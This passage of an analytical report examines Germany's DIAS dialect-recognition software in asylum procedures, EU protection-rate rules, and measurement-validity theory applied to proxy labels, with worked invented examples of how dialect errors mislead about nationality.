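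Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published the first list of these countries in *Countries of citizenship with an asylum recognition rate for international protection* (2026). ECRE, a network of refugee organisations, counts 118 countries on it, which accounted for 55% of applicants in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Communication on a publication of the specific list of third countries* (2026), Eurostat will issue a list once a year and will not republish it when countries correct their data, so authorities have to check the online database for changes.

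The rule makes sense for some nationalities. The EUAA reports that 3% of decisions on Bangladeshis in the first half of 2026 granted protection, and that the rate was low in all the countries that decided most of these cases, from below 1% in Greece to 12% in France. These applicants will usually get the same decision from a fast procedure as from a slow one.

The argument is weaker for Iraqis, 18.4% of whom received protection at the first decision in 2025. That figure leaves out humanitarian status, which some countries grant under national law. Including it raises the rate to 37%, according to ECRE. The list also does not account for appeals. Across the EU, 17% of appeal decisions in 2025 granted refugee status or subsidiary protection. If half of the refused Iraqis appealed and 17% of those appeals succeeded, the share with one of these two statuses would rise from 18.4% to about 25%,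 which is above the threshold.

Nationality can also trigger an accelerated procedure if the applicant's country is on a list of "safe countries of origin". The European Parliament's *Establishment of a list of safe countries of origin at Union level* names Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia among them. Applicants can rebut the presumption that they would be safe, but they must do so within the shorter procedure.

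### What a wrong nationality costs

A correct dialect label often doesn't show whether the 20% rule applies. The percentages below are Eurostat's protection rates for 2025.

| Correct dialect label | Nationality not on the list | Nationality on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | Syrian | Lebanese (11.6%), Jordanian (10.4%) |
| Iraqi Arabic | Syrian, from near the Iraqi border | Iraqi (18.4%) |
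| Dari | Afghan | Pakistani (13.3%) |

The woman from a Syrian town on the Euphrates has speech that sounds Iraqi. If border officials record her as Iraqi, she falls under the 20% rule and into the border procedure. If they also conclude that she lied about being Syrian, she would have to go through it whatever Iraq's protection rate, because the regulation also requires it for applicants who intentionally mislead the authorities about their nationality. Officials must first give her a full opportunity to explain herself.

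The officer examining her claim would then consider the dangers she would face in Iraq, where she has never lived. If the officer refuses the claim, she has five to ten days to appeal, depending on the country, instead of two weeks to a month. Manzotti points out that such an appeal does not automatically suspend her removal. She can ask a court to let her stay until it decides, but she may have as little as five days to do so.

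The law provides ways to correct the mistake. An authority must stop the border procedure when the reason for it no longer applies, and must still examine her claim individually. However, Manzotti cites evidence that changing a recorded nationality during an asylum procedure can be extremely complex. She would have to do it quickly, probably without documents, and with a language report that appears to contradict her.

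The opposite mistake can also lead to a wrong decision. If officials record a Lebanese man as Syrian, he avoids the 20% rule, but the officer will assess what would happen to him in Syria. He might receive protection that he doesn't need, or be refused although he is in danger in Lebanon.

### A protection rate is a record of decisions

The protection rate for Syrians in the EU and a few neighbouring countries was 90% in 2024, 28% in 2025 and 19% in the first half of 2026, according to the EUAA. The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 removed one major source of danger, so a lower rate was to be expected. But in the first half of 2026, Germany granted protection in 7% of its Syrian cases, France in 74% and Italy in 90%.

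The EUAA reasonably warns that such gaps do not prove that countries judge the same cases differently, because applicants' circumstances and national policies also vary. But applicants' circumstances could explain a gap of 83 percentage points only if Syrians who apply in Italy were in far greater danger than those who apply in Germany.

Germany made about 29,000 of the almost 45,000 decisions on Syrians, so the average mostly reflects German practice. Without Germany, the rate would have been roughly 40%. If the EU-wide rate for all of 2026 is 20% or lower, Syria will join the next list. Italy would then generally have to put Syrians who arrive by sea through the border procedure, largely because Germany had refused so many others.

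Administrative choices can also change the protection rate when the danger stays the same. After Assad's fall, eighteen EU countries suspended decisions on Syrians. ECRE explains that authorities sometimes continue to issue clear grants or clear refusals during such a pause, which pushes the rate up or down. Many refusals are also unrelated to danger, such as when another EU country has already given the applicant protection. In Belgium in 2025, the protection rate was 28% when ECRE counted all refusals, but 44% when it counted only those based on the claim's merits.

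### Predicting the decision

A developer might skip dialect and nationality and train a model on past asylum cases, with facts about the applicants as inputs and "granted" or "refused" as the target label Y. This label seems much closer to the real question than a dialect region is, and the model could easily reach high accuracy. In the first half of 2026, predicting refusal for every Bangladeshi applicant would have been correct about 97% of the time.

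But some inputs could make the model more accurate without containing any information about the danger an applicant faces. In the same period, Greece made about 4,600 decisions on Sudanese applicants and granted protection in 75% of them, while France made about 2,700 and granted it in 42%. A program that predicted a grant for all of these people would have matched 63% of the decisions. If the deciding country were added as an input, the program could predict grants in Greece and refusals in France, and its accuracy would rise to 69%.

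Some of that gain might reflect real differences between the Sudanese who apply in each country. The rest would come from the classifier learning how Greek and French officials decide, which has no bearing on what would happen to an applicant in Sudan. Similarly, in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulation, including the level of policing improved predictions of arrests but could make predictions of crime worse. A test against past decisions could not separate the two sources of the gain, because both would improve the score.

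Asylum decisions can differ between judges as well as between countries. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) uses predictive models to analyse "extraneous factors" in US immigration court decisions. This is a good use for a model of past decisions, because the researchers want to know about the decisions themselves. If the judge's identity or politics helps to predict the outcome of otherwise similar cases, the outcome cannot be a pure measure of the danger the applicant faces.

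The label can even change for the same person. Appeal bodies granted some form of protection in 25% of their decisions in Germany in 2025, 46% in the Netherlands and 82% in Italy. Many of the people granted protection on appeal had first been recorded as "refused". New evidence or events in their home countries may explain some of the reversals, but a developer would still have to choose which decision to train on.

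Appeals probably improve the labels overall, since they correct some mistakes. But even a final decision is only a judgement about whether someone is a refugee. According to UNHCR's handbook, a person is a refugee from the moment they meet the definition and "does not become a refugee because of recognition". An applicant whom every court has wrongly refused is still a refugee, yet a model that predicted the refusal would be scored as correct.

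### The outcomes nobody sees

To predict danger instead of asylum decisions, a developer would need to know what happened to people after they returned. According to ECRE, the EU's asylum agency collects statistics on access to the procedure, reception, decisions, appeals and resettlement. That list doesn't include what happens to refused applicants after they return, and authorities rarely record it. Some refused applicants never return, and those who suffer persecution may be in prison, in hiding or dead.

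Better records would solve only part of the problem because of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular earlier decision. A country doesn't send back people it has granted protection, so nobody can observe what would have happened to them if they had gone back.

Suppose a country decides 1,000 cases, protects 300 people and returns the other 700. It follows all 700 and finds that 35 of them, or 5%, suffer persecution. If none of the 300 would have been persecuted on return, the rate for the original 1,000 would have been 3.5%. If all of them would have been, it would have been 33.5%. The country would learn of 35 people it should probably have protected, but it could not identify anyone it had protected unnecessarily.

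A model trained on the 700 might also give a well-known dissident a low risk score. If officers protect nearly all prominent opposition activists, the activists among those returned will mostly be minor figures whom their governments ignore. Activism would then look fairly safe in the training data, because officers had kept the prominent activists out of it.

In other fields, researchers can fill such gaps with an experiment. A bank, for example, could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally turn down and see who repays. But an asylum authority can't return a random sample of people it believes to be in danger.

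Differences between countries' asylum decisions could provide some of the missing information. Germany refuses many Syrians whom Italy might have protected, so following those who return from Germany would show what happens to some people like those missing from Italy's data. But this would work only if the Syrians who return from Germany were similar to those Italy protects in the ways that affect their risk, and it would not show what would happen to people whom every country protects.

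Even a complete record of what happened to people after return would not quite match the legal question. A one in four chance of imprisonment may well be enough for a well-founded fear, yet about three in four people who faced that risk would appear in the data as safe. Under EU law, authorities also cannot expect applicants to hide a belief or behaviour inherent to their identity to avoid persecution. If a gay man was refused protection and stayed safe after return only by concealing his relationship for the rest of his life, his refusal would appear correct in the data, although the law entitled him to protection.

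## What evidence does measurement theory require?

Psychologists often want to measure things that no record contains, such as a person's anxiety or intelligence. In the early 1950s, an American Psychological Association committee had to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out an answer that later theorists have mostly extended or attacked.

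For Cronbach and Meehl, the evidence required depends on whether there is a good criterion, meaning an independent record of what the tester wants to know. If there is, the tester computes the correlation between people's test scores and the criterion for the same people (a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). An employer could check this way whether a test with blocks predicts good work. If no criterion is entirely adequate, the tester has to combine many kinds of indirect evidence that the test measures the intended construct, a process Cronbach and Meehl called construct validation.

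The records of the state concerned are a good criterion for nationality, but no good criterion exists for the risk of persecution. The inference from dialect to nationality is therefore one of the easier ones to test, although the German government says it has no figure for its error rate.

### Building a case from indirect evidence

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety is claiming more, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies might find that X also correlates with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or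 career aims. These results would fit anxiety much better than ambition.

Similarly, dialect accuracy needs little interpretation if the only claim is that DIAS reproduces dialect labels. An officer who treats the label as a sign of where someone grew up needs more evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted that evidence to come from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. They insisted on "explicit, public steps of inference" and warned that a finespun set of rationalisations was no substitute. A network for place of socialisation might include these predictions:

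- Siblings who grew up together usually get the same label.
- People who left a region at 25 sound more like its other inhabitants than people who left at five.
- Several years in Cairo shift a Sudanese speaker's result towards Egyptian Arabic.
- Changing the telephone or the picture makes little difference.

BAMF could test all of these on volunteers whose histories it knows. If siblings often got different labels, BAMF would have to doubt that the labels show where people grew up, no matter how accurately the classifier identified dialects.

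Separating two groups too well can also be evidence against a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its developers checked by comparing churchgoers with other people. The two groups' scores should differ on average but overlap, because attendance and attitude are different things. Similarly, developers should be suspicious if a dialect program separates Syrian from Lebanese nationals almost perfectly, since many people on either side of that border speak much alike. The program may have learned to recognise the offices where staff recorded each group.

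Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a test's variation reflects the construct. Suppose they define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%, so that share is between 36% and 84%. A study of DIAS could likewise estimate how much of the variation in its percentages comes from the telephone line or the speaker's nervousness.

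### Agreement between different methods

If DIAS and a human analyst both classify an applicant's speech as Dari, the value of their agreement depends on how much their methods differ. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Many comparisons fall somewhere in between.

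Running DIAS on two recordings that one person made on the same afternoon would test its reliability. Comparing its results with an analyst's is more informative, but both depend on the person's speech. For the Hazara man from Quetta whose family holds Pakistani citizenship, both would correctly identify Dari, and an officer could draw the same wrong conclusion from either. A consulate's answer or a parent's passport would be much more independent evidence of his nationality.

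Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also asked for discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure is distinct from measures of other things. Their example of a test that lacked it is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three parts of the test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding parts of a test of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

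The measurement method also affects the scores. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected the children's general opinion of each classmate.

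To detect this problem, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree to a useful degree. They should also agree more closely than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more closely than measures of different traits that use the same method. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed even the easier of these requirements.

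DIAS uses one method, a picture description over an office telephone. If it measured nationality, its labels should follow nationality more closely than where people grew up. Testing this requires people such as Syrians raised in Egypt and Egyptians raised in Syria, because both explanations predict the same label for Syrians raised in Syria. The labels would presumably follow upbringing in both groups, which would be evidence that DIAS measures socialisation rather than nationality.

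### Origin analysis as a language test

Specialists in language testing have experience with this kind of evidence because universities and employers rely on their tests. In *LADO as a Language Test*, Verrips, McNamara and Van Den Hazelkamp (2016) asked what would follow from treating origin analysis as a language test and holding it to the requirements such tests must meet. The article won an award from the International Language Testing Association, and the jury's commendation said it applies the validation steps of Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, to decisions in the asylum process (University of Melbourne, *Professor Tim McNamara and Dutch colleagues awarded for best article*).

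Kane treats validation as an argument. The tester writes down every inference between a person's performance and the final decision, and then looks for evidence for each. Van der Walt, in *The meaning and uses of language test scores*, contrasts such an approach with earlier attempts at validation, which were often an unsystematic "toolkit". For DIAS, the argument would need at least five inferences:

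| Inference | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The label names the dialect in the recording | Accuracy on recordings with carefully checked labels |
| Another recording of the same person would get the same label | Repeated recordings with different pictures, telephones and days |
| The dialect shows where the person was socialised | Results for speakers with known histories, including people who have moved |
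| The person is a national of the state where the socialisation took place | Confirmed nationalities of people like those the authority tests |
| Using the report leads to better decisions | A comparison of decisions made with and without reports |

The German government's accuracy figures support only the first inference. The fourth inference most clearly lacks support. No general rule links upbringing to nationality, so an authority would need evidence about the particular groups it tests, which raising dialect accuracy from 87% to 99% would not provide.

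The same analysis applies to human analysts, though they have somewhat more evidence for the third inference because they can ask about a speaker's history. The Dutch amnesty study is relevant to the fourth inference, but its eight published cases are far too few to support a general rule.

Kane's approach depends on someone writing down the whole argument. Samuel Messick pointed out in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that an argument may be incomplete or miss the real issue. His example was Kane's analysis of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. The analysis examined seven assumptions but not whether a single total score was appropriate, even though a total lets strength in one skill hide weakness in another.

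If an authority's staff compare its software's results with claimed origins, as BAMF's do, the written argument has to cover the inference from dialect to nationality. The authority could easily leave that inference out by claiming only that the software identifies dialects.

### Does nationality cause speech?

Some theorists think these approaches make validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlation is not enough, since a bathroom scale does not measure height even though taller people tend to weigh more. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

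On this definition, it is reasonable to say that DIAS measures dialect, since the way people speak clearly affects its percentages. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. Speakers do differ, but the boundary between Gulf and Levantine Arabic depends partly on who draws it.

Nationality and speech are related mainly because they share a cause, a family's history:

family history → place of upbringing → speech

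family history → nationality

If Jordan naturalised the Iraqi man who grew up in Amman, his nationality would change overnight, but his vowels would not.

Nationality has some effect on speech, because it can determine where a family may live, which schools admit the children and whether a government expels them, and therefore whom the children learn to speak from. So whether DIAS is a valid measure of nationality depends on how much causal influence the definition of validity requires.

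In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues that validity can't be defined by a fixed amount of causal influence from the attribute on the results. If validity required all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, to cause variations in the results, even the best intelligence tests would fail, because motivation and mood also affect scores. But if any causal effect were enough, far too many measures would pass. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure, so a survey of leisure travel would be a valid measure of intelligence. By the same reasoning, DIAS would be a valid measure of nationality.

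Larroulet Philippi considers this lenient version the most plausible reading of Borsboom and colleagues. Because they separate validity from the other virtues of a test, they could reply that the travel survey is valid but of poor quality. Larroulet Philippi sees little point in calling a measure valid if even such a survey qualifies, and argues that a measure can be valid only for a purpose. For example, the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale may work well enough for comparing how common depression is in two regions. But because it includes questions about sleep, it could make a sleeping pill look like an antidepressant in a drug trial.

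Larroulet Philippi also notes that most philosophers who write about measurement do not insist on a direct causal effect, and that some accept measures that share a cause with the attribute. A falling barometer, for instance, does not measure a storm, but it is a useful warning because low pressure causes both. The causal account is still valuable because it shows when such a measure will fail. A barometer carried up a mountain falls without any storm. Dialect fails as a sign of nationality in the same way when a family has raised its children in exile.

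Speech can be a cause of persecution. If a militia picks people out at a checkpoint by their accents, an applicant's dialect adds to the danger. A recording would then be relevant whatever the applicant's nationality, because the militia would react to the accent.

### Can harm make a measure invalid?

Messick defined validity most broadly. He applied it to both the meaning of test scores and the actions people base on them, so it included the consequences of using a test. Under this definition, a good correlation with a criterion could never establish validity by itself.

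Dialect has two faults as a measure of nationality. It leaves out some of what determines nationality, such as descent and naturalisation. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. Dialect also varies for reasons unrelated to nationality, such as a few years in another country or a habit of speaking formally to officials. He called this construct-irrelevant variance. These faults can make a result wrongly contradict a true claim of nationality or wrongly support a false one, as when an Egyptian who grew up in Damascus sounds Syrian.

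Messick held that whether harm counts against a test's validity depends on the source of the harm, though people sometimes take him to mean that any harmful test is invalid. Suppose a man from Cairo falsely says that he is Syrian, DIAS labels his speech Egyptian, and the report helps an officer discover the truth. The man is worse off because of an accurate result, which Messick would treat as a question of social policy. If a Syrian woman who grew up in Cairo gets the same label and loses her case, the harm comes from treating her upbringing as her nationality, so it counts against the validity of that use.

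Kane's approach leads to a similar conclusion, because the decision is part of the argument that needs support. Evidence of wrongful refusals could undermine the case for using DIAS reports without casting doubt on the dialect labels. Borsboom and colleagues disagree with both. They treat validity as a fact about what affects the scores, so the harm or benefit of using a test can't change whether it is valid. They could still condemn its use on other grounds.

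Part of this disagreement is about words. Larroulet Philippi distinguishes validity (whether an instrument measures something) from validation (whether anyone has good reason to believe that it does). By that distinction, Messick's definition describes validation. DIAS could predict nationality well for Moroccans even though nobody has shown that it does.

People in an asylum office usually take "valid" to mean that a measure is approved for use. If BAMF called DIAS valid because it detects dialects, an officer could reasonably assume that its results were suitable for checking nationality. Messick's and Kane's usage is therefore safer there. Borsboom's definition is still a useful check, because a tool can save an authority time and money without measuring what officers think it measures.

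### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* helped bring these ideas into machine learning. It adapts to computer systems several of the psychologists' forms of evidence, including convergent, discriminant and consequential validity. It also treats fairness itself as a construct, which a statistical measure may capture badly.

Guerdan and colleagues turned the distinction between measurement and prediction into two functions. The measurement model gives the developer's best estimate of the real target Y* from the recorded data:

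Ŷ* = Fₘ(X, Z, D, Y)

Here X stands for the inputs, D for past decisions and Y for one or more recorded outcomes. Z is information that the developer has while building the model but will not have when people use it. The prediction model then learns to estimate Ŷ* from what will be available in use, usually X alone:

Ŷ = Fₚ(X)

A developer who simply trains on Y has in effect chosen the measurement model Ŷ* = Y.

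DIAS predicts a dialect, and an officer then decides what that dialect implies about nationality. The measurement model therefore depends partly on the officer's judgment. If one officer accepted a Gulf Arabic result for a Yemeni applicant and another did not, they would be using different measurement models with the same software. BAMF would have to write down which results it considers compatible with which nationalities before anyone could test the whole procedure.

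Guerdan and colleagues also describe five sources of "target variable bias", meaning systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the one in the data. Only one of these, outcome measurement error, can arise when the decision doesn't affect the outcome.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Dialect region | Persecution risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the real target | Yes: a Moroccan channel's label for an Algerian guest | Yes: a wrongful refusal recorded as "no risk" |
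| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | No | Yes: protection prevents persecution |
| Selective labels | The data show the outcome only after one of the possible decisions | No | Yes: nobody sees what return would have meant for people with protection |
| Selection bias | Facts about people influenced earlier decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented | No | Yes: prominent activists are missing from data on returns |
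| Confounding | Something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | No | Yes: an officer saw a convincing threat letter that the data leave out |

An asylum decision cannot change how someone spoke in an earlier recording, so dialect has only one "yes". Similarly, refusing protection does not change an applicant's nationality. But a single source of bias can make a classifier useless. If officers use dialect to judge nationality, outcome measurement error affects every person whose dialect is associated with a country other than their country of nationality.

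Dialect data can also be unrepresentative for reasons unrelated to asylum decisions, for example because a collection contains far more Levantine than Iraqi speech. Past decisions could still affect the labels if BAMF trained DIAS on applicants' recordings and labelled each one with the origin that officers had accepted. The software would then reproduce some of the officers' mistakes.

Persecution risk has all five problems. Even if a developer followed every applicant for ten years and recorded who suffered persecution, intervention effects would distort the data. Dissidents with protection in Germany would mostly be safe there, so a simple model would predict that dissidents face little danger. The authority needs to know what would happen to them without protection. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this is a causal question, and answering it requires assumptions about an outcome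 that the data do not contain. If officers also relied on unrecorded facts, standard methods of causal inference cannot fully correct the bias.

More recently, researchers have argued that developers should justify what they conclude from a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka made this argument about benchmarks in 2025, and Coston applied the idea of discriminant validity to predictive algorithms in 2026. She wants developers to name in advance the outcomes an algorithm should not be predicting, then check that it predicts its intended outcome better. A tool for diagnosing depression, for example, should not be better at detecting chronic pain.

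Coston borrows a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. Measuring dialect accuracy doesn't test a claim about nationality in this way, because DIAS would get the same score on the same recordings whether all the speakers or only half of them were nationals of the countries where they grew up.

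Coston also separates validity from fairness, since an algorithm can meet a fairness standard while predicting the wrong thing. Developers often respond to unequal error rates by adjusting a model until its errors are spread more evenly across groups. If BAMF did this and made DIAS equally accurate for Syrian and Yemeni speakers, DIAS would still be predicting their dialects. Coston argues that developers who cannot establish validity should reconsider what they are trying to predict, including whether prediction suits the task at all.

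## How much error does the proxy add that accuracy scores miss?

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often DIAS misleads officers about nationality, but an invented example can show how such errors arise and how few of them a test of dialect accuracy would detect.

Suppose 10,000 people tell an asylum office that they are Syrian, and 9,000 of them are. Officers expect Syrians to speak Levantine Arabic, and 80% of the genuine Syrians do. The others grew up near the Iraqi border, in Egypt or elsewhere. Half of the 1,000 false claimants also speak Levantine Arabic, some because they come from Lebanon or Jordan. The software reports Levantine for 87% of the people who speak it and 4% of the people who don't.

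Every number in this example is invented except the 87%, which was DIAS's dialect accuracy for Arabic in 2023. That figure covers five dialects together, but the example applies it to Levantine alone.

| | Genuine Syrians | False claimants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Speak Levantine Arabic | 7,200 | 500 |
| Speak it, and the software reports it | 6,264 | 435 |
| Don't speak it, but the software reports it | 72 | 20 |
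| Get a report that contradicts their claim | 2,664 | 545 |

The reports contradict 3,209 people, of whom only 545 (17%) made a false claim and the rest told the truth. A contradiction is still some evidence that a claim is false, because only 10% of all the claims were false.

A test of dialect accuracy would count only 936 of the 2,664 wrong contradictions as errors. Those 936 people speak Levantine, and the software failed to detect it. The other 1,728 people speak a different dialect, and the software correctly reported that they don't speak Levantine.

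A perfect dialect classifier would therefore raise the share of correct contradictions only from 17% to 22%, because it would contradict the claims of 1,800 genuine Syrians and 500 false claimants.

The software in the example separates Levantine from other speech with 89% accuracy. If officers decided nationality from its reports alone, they would be right for 69% of people. If they ignored the software and believed everyone's stated nationality, they would be right for 90%. A report may still help an officer choose which questions to ask.

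### Why the base rate matters

The meaning of a contradiction also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims tested that are false. Only that share changes in the next table.

| False claims among 10,000 | Contradictions that are right, with the software | With a perfect dialect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 65% | 71% |

Nobody knows the base rate for DIAS. BAMF's service instruction, *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, allows the test for applicants who lack valid papers or whose statements about their origin raise doubts. False claims may well be more common in this group than among all applicants.

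The group of people tested has also changed. According to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), an answer to parliament from 20 November, uses of DIAS fell from the equivalent of 13% of first asylum applications in 2023 to 2% in 2024. Five BAMF offices accounted for 86% of uses in 2024, up from 13% the year before. If those offices tested mainly people they had doubts about, the base rate could have risen sharply, and an officer should have interpreted the same report differently in 2024 than in 2023.

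### The formula

The calculation in the example follows a general formula:

P(reported dialect | Y\*) = Σ P(reported dialect | d) × P(d | Y\*)

The sum runs over every dialect d that people might actually speak. The probability of a Levantine report is 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 70.4% for genuine Syrians and 0.87 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 45.5% for false claimants. Reports therefore contradict the claims of 29.6% of genuine Syrians and 54.5% of false claimants.

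Developers can estimate P(reported dialect | d) by testing the software on labelled recordings. P(d | Y\*), the share of each nationality that speaks each dialect, depends on where people grew up, so changing the software cannot alter it.

The formula assumes that, for speakers of the same dialect, the software's errors do not depend on nationality. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that if labelling mistakes in a dataset don't depend on the inputs once the true class is known, they don't depend on any classifier's predictions either. By the same reasoning, the assumption holds for any software if recordings contain no clues to nationality beyond the dialect.

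Real recordings probably contain such clues, because "Levantine" covers several countries' accents. If most of the Levantine training recordings came from Lebanon, the software might fail to label Syrians as Levantine more often than Lebanese people pretending to be Syrian. A contradiction would then be even weaker evidence of a false claim than the formula suggests.

### The range for accuracy on nationality

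We can bound a classifier's accuracy on Y\* with two numbers, without the full formula. Let a be its accuracy on the target label Y, and let b be the share of people for whom Y agrees with Y\*. Suppose both labels are binary, so a person either speaks the expected dialect or doesn't, and either has the claimed nationality or doesn't.

With two classes, the result is right about nationality if the classifier and the label are both right or both wrong, because two mistakes cancel. For example, a Jordanian who falsely claims to be Syrian may speak Levantine Arabic. If the software fails to recognise the dialect, the report correctly contradicts his claim.

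Let x be the share of people for whom both are wrong. The share for whom both are right is then a + b − 1 + x, so

accuracy on Y\* = a + b − 1 + 2x

If a + b is at least 1, the two kinds of mistake might not overlap at all. Then x is 0 and the accuracy is a + b − 1, its lowest possible value. The largest x can be is the smaller of the two error rates, 1 − a and 1 − b, which gives the highest possible accuracy, 1 − |a − b|.

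In the worked example, a is 89% and b is 77%, so accuracy on nationality must be between 66% and 88%. The actual accuracy, 69%, is near the bottom of that range because the mistakes cancel for only 137 of the 10,000 people. As a approaches 100%, both ends of the range approach b, so a perfect dialect classifier would be right about nationality for 77% of these people.

*A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) derives related bounds for when researchers have no satisfactory reference labels. Changing one label in a reference set of m examples can change precision or recall by at most 1/m. An upper limit on the number of wrong reference labels therefore also gives an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy.

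BAMF has published an estimate of a but not of b, which depends on how often applicants of each nationality speak the dialect that officers expect.

### Does a 19% contradiction rate mean fraud?

In the first half of 2023, 19% of DIAS reports did not support the applicant's account. If all applicants were honest and spoke the expected dialect, and the software were 87% accurate, one might expect 13%. It is tempting to attribute the other six percentage points to fraud, but there are several reasons not to:

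- The two figures cover different people. The 87% is for Arabic only, whereas Afghans accounted for 23% of uses in 2023. DIAS had scored only 73% on Dari and Farsi in 2022. If that error rate applied to all the Afghans, the expected share would rise from 13% to about 16%, which removes half of the gap.
- The 87% comes from test recordings, while the 19% comes from applicants and from entries that staff make by hand.
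- A correct label can contradict a true claim, as it does for 1,728 people in the worked example.
- A wrong label doesn't always lead to a contradiction, because an officer might accept "Iraqi" from someone who says he comes from eastern Syria.
- False claimants who speak the expected dialect mostly get supporting reports, so fraud could also be more common than the gap suggests.

The same 19% could occur with very different amounts of fraud. The table below keeps the error rates from the worked example and changes only which people speak which dialect.

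| False claims | Genuine claimants who speak the expected dialect | False claimants who speak it | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | – | 19% |
| 7% | 100% | None | 19% |
| 14% | 100% | 50% | 19% |

BAMF's other tools give quite different rates. In the first half of 2023, the name-analysis program failed to support 27% of applicants' accounts, according to the Bundesregierung. Mrkaja cites government figures from 2022 in which phone-data analysis "refuted" the applicant's identity in about 3% of cases. These cannot all be the fraud rate, though they needn't match, because BAMF uses the tools on different groups and often gets no result from names or phones.

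Comparing nationalities doesn't settle the matter either. Officers would presumably expect Levantine Arabic from both Syrians and Lebanese, yet German government figures for 2021 show that the reports did not support the claims of 30.9% of people recorded as Syrian and 20.4% of those recorded as Lebanese. The gap could arise because more people falsely claimed to be Syrian, since Syrians had a better chance of protection, or because Syria has more people who speak something other than Levantine Arabic.

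The rate also depends on which nationalities BAMF tests. Algerians made up 2% of uses in 2023 but 16% in the first ten months of 2026. If reports still rarely contradict what Algerians say, their larger share will lower the overall rate even if the software and the amount of fraud stay the same.

### What more data can improve

More training recordings would probably make the software in the worked example better at recognising Levantine Arabic. At first this would also make the reports better evidence of nationality, since they would contradict fewer Levantine-speaking Syrians. But the improvement would end once the software recognised every dialect correctly, and the reports would still contradict 1,800 genuine Syrians, including the 72 whom the weaker software had supported by accident.

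*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which a classifier that gets close to the best possible performance on the recorded label also gets close to the best possible on the true one. This holds if the best possible classifier is the same for both labels and the labelling errors meet slightly stronger conditions. More data then helps with both.

The worked example fails this condition. Of the 2,300 people who don't speak Levantine Arabic, 1,800, or 78%, are Syrian, so the best guess based on dialect alone is still that each of them is Syrian. But a dialect classifier will label their speech as something other than Levantine, and officers who equate Levantine with Syrian will think this contradicts a claim to be Syrian. More data of the same kind would make the software produce this misleading result more consistently. To improve predictions of nationality,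 BAMF would need a different kind of data, such as confirmed nationalities.

### Who gets the wrong results

The errors in the example are unevenly distributed. Reports contradict 13% of the genuine Syrians who speak Levantine Arabic and 96% of those who don't. The second group makes up a fifth of the genuine Syrians but receives 65% of the wrong contradictions. A perfect dialect classifier would change the rates to 0% and 100%, so improving the software would reduce total errors but make them more unequal.

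Repeating the test wouldn't help this group much. If the software's mistakes were independent from one recording to the next, only about 2% of the Levantine speakers would be contradicted twice. But a woman from a town near the Iraqi border would probably be contradicted every time, because the software is responding to how she really speaks. An officer might take the repeated result as confirmation that she is lying.

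Verfassungsblog identifies three groups for whom DIAS is likely to be less reliable: people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and people whose speech has changed during long migrations. BAMF says it uses DIAS only for applicants who speak one of the dialects in its models. But staff can't easily identify people in these three groups beforehand, because they use the software when they are unsure where someone comes from.

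Minority speakers may also have no suitable label. In 2022 the government planned to add a Kurdish model, but Kurdish was not among the languages it listed in November 2023. A Kurdish Syrian who describes the picture in Arabic may have an accent that fits none of the five Arabic groups well. Having a label doesn't guarantee a match either. DIAS has an Egyptian label, but in the first half of 2022 reports did not support that origin for 40.6% of people recorded as Egyptian. That percentage may be based on as few as 32 cases.

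### When the inputs reveal a person's group

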